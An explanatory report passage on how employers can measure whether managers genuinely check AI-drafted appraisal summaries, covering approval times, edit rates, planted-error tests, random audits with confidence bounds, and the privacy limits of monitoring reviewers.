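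The employer should also break the figures down by rating. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer that scored job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager could open every applicant's answers and was instructed in the training materials to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. In appraisal, managers might similarly read the files of promotion candidates closely and skim those of the lowest-rated staff, and an average for the whole department would hide the difference.

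*Time before approval* is mainly useful for spotting approvals made too quickly for the manager to have checked the summary. Nobody can check 12 claims in 40 seconds, unless they read the records earlier. A long time is weak evidence of checking, because the manager may have left the summary open while doing something else.

Edit rates show how much managers change. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients often use edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. This measure treats all words alike, so deleting "often" barely changes the score, while changing the tone throughout produces a high one. A low edit rate can also mean that the summaries are good. Counting changes of substance, such as a corrected number or a deleted claim,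 would be better.

Figures on how often people follow an AI system are ambiguous in the same way. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers accepted the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but considers it a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgment.

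*Upheld corrections* are errors that an employee reported and someone else confirmed. Each one in an approved summary is an error the reviewer certainly missed, which none of the other figures can establish. But a low number may only mean that employees never see the summaries or are afraid to complain. If the number rises after an employer opens its records to staff, the checking has probably not become worse.

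When two people check the same summaries, their results give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, there are 15 in total. Together they found 14, so both missed one. The real number missed is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss plausible errors.

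### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give reviewers summaries with known errors and count how many they find. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, argue that a checklist can confirm that a reviewer had training and an override button, but not that the review works. Testing whether people detect wrong outputs gives better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not hold for another tool or kind of decision.

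Planted errors must never enter a real record. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. In a live appraisal, a manager who missed a planted error might lower someone's rating because of it. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only where they do not harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. An employer can meet that condition by inventing employees and writing complete files for them.

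Suppose an employer plants 40 errors in practice files and its managers catch 22. The catch rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 69%. If the managers then had training and caught 28 of 40 new errors, the rate would rise to 70%, but that difference could easily be chance. The employer would need about 380 planted errors to narrow the interval to plus or minus five percentage points.

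If managers catch 55% of errors, about 38% of 12-claim summaries would still contain at least one error after checking, assuming the unedited Yale error rate and independent errors. The figure would be 47% at the low end of the interval for the catch rate and 28% at the high end.

A practice test can make reviewers look better than they are, because it usually contains far more errors than real files do, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

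The effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers inserted known cases into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice with 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images showed cancer, and none of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. They missed more cancers than in a separate session where cancers were common. The size of the effect may differ for text, because comparing sentences is a different task from searching an image.

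A test with a realistic error rate takes many hours. If half of the claims in the practice files are wrong, 80 claims are enough to include 40 errors, and checking them takes an hour. At the unedited Yale rate, the test needs about 470 claims and nearly six hours, which ten managers could share at 35 minutes each. At an error rate of 1%, it needs 4,000 claims and 50 hours. Most employers will have to use practice files with a higher error rate than real summaries have, and treat the result as optimistic.

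Airports face the same problem with weapons in baggage. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require software that inserts images of fictitious threats into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. An employer can copy the immediate feedback by showing managers the planted errors as soon as they finish a practice file.

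Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. Planted errors that are obviously false, such as a claim that an accountant won an Olympic medal, would also make a poor test. The best planted errors are based on ones that managers and employees have already found in real summaries, transferred to invented people. The test should include fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, with a separate result for each. It should also count the correct claims that managers wrongly changed, because a manager who distrusts everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

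Even well-written invented files are limited as a test, because managers have never worked with the employees in them and can't draw on the memories that help them in a real appraisal. The managers also know they are being tested, and they have no favourites among the invented employees.

### Auditing finished summaries

An audit measures the errors that remain in real summaries after managers have approved them. HR picks claims from the summaries at random, and someone who was not involved in the appraisals checks each claim against the records.

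If the auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly drawn claims, the employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct claims would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 5%. For any sample without errors, three divided by the number of claims gives a quick approximation of this limit. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

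Checking 300 claims takes 3 hours and 45 minutes at the usual 45 seconds each. The result holds only if the auditor catches every error. An auditor who catches only 70% could find no errors in 300 claims even if the error rate were 1.4%. Errors may also cluster within summaries, so drawing one claim from each of 300 summaries gives a stronger result than drawing all 300 from 25 summaries.

Checking a sample of the summary's claims can't reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, the auditor should draw comments at random from the records and ask whether the summary should have included them, since not every omission is a fault. The audit of emergency notes compared AI drafts with notes that six physicians wrote unaided, and 21 of the 36 unaided notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. In appraisal, it could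 also mean that managers overlook the same things the software leaves out.

The EDPS checklist recommends sampling both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and gives 10% of decision records as an example sample size. An audit of that size would miss nine out of ten bad summaries. It also usually comes too late for the employee because, as the EDPS notes in its 2025 report, people review sampled decisions after those decisions have taken effect. An employer could hold the audit between the managers' approval and the calibration meeting, while there is still time to correct the summary. The results no longer apply once the vendor changes the model or the prompt, and HR then has to draw a new sample.

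### Whether to monitor the reviewers

A log of every comment a manager opens, with times, is a detailed record of how that manager works. It is the manager's personal data under the GDPR, so the employer needs a clear purpose for it and a date for deleting it. An AI tool that scored managers on how well they check summaries could itself fall into the AI Act's high-risk class.

There is a good argument for some monitoring, because the manager's decision affects an employee's pay or job, and the employee can rarely find out whether the manager opened the records. But the employer does not need to track every click. The manager's written note can show what they checked in each file, while the software reports opening rates and times only for whole departments. HR would look at an individual log only when an employee disputes an appraisal. The drawbacks are that a department's average can hide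 one manager who never opens anything, and that it does not protect privacy in a department with two managers.

Planted-error tests are a poor basis for judging individual managers. If a manager catches five of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 24% to 76%, so the test cannot distinguish a careless reviewer from a good one. Disciplining managers over these results would also teach them to flag anything doubtful and click on every link.

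The EDPS advises organisations to look for the causes of a failure before blaming the reviewer who missed it. If a manager approved 13 summaries in one afternoon without opening a source, HR should ask who assigned them all for that day. Both the EDPS checklist and the ICO's audit guidance call for limits on reviewers' workload, and an employer can base a limit on how long its own checks take. At nine minutes a summary, checking the claims alone would take almost two hours for 13 summaries.
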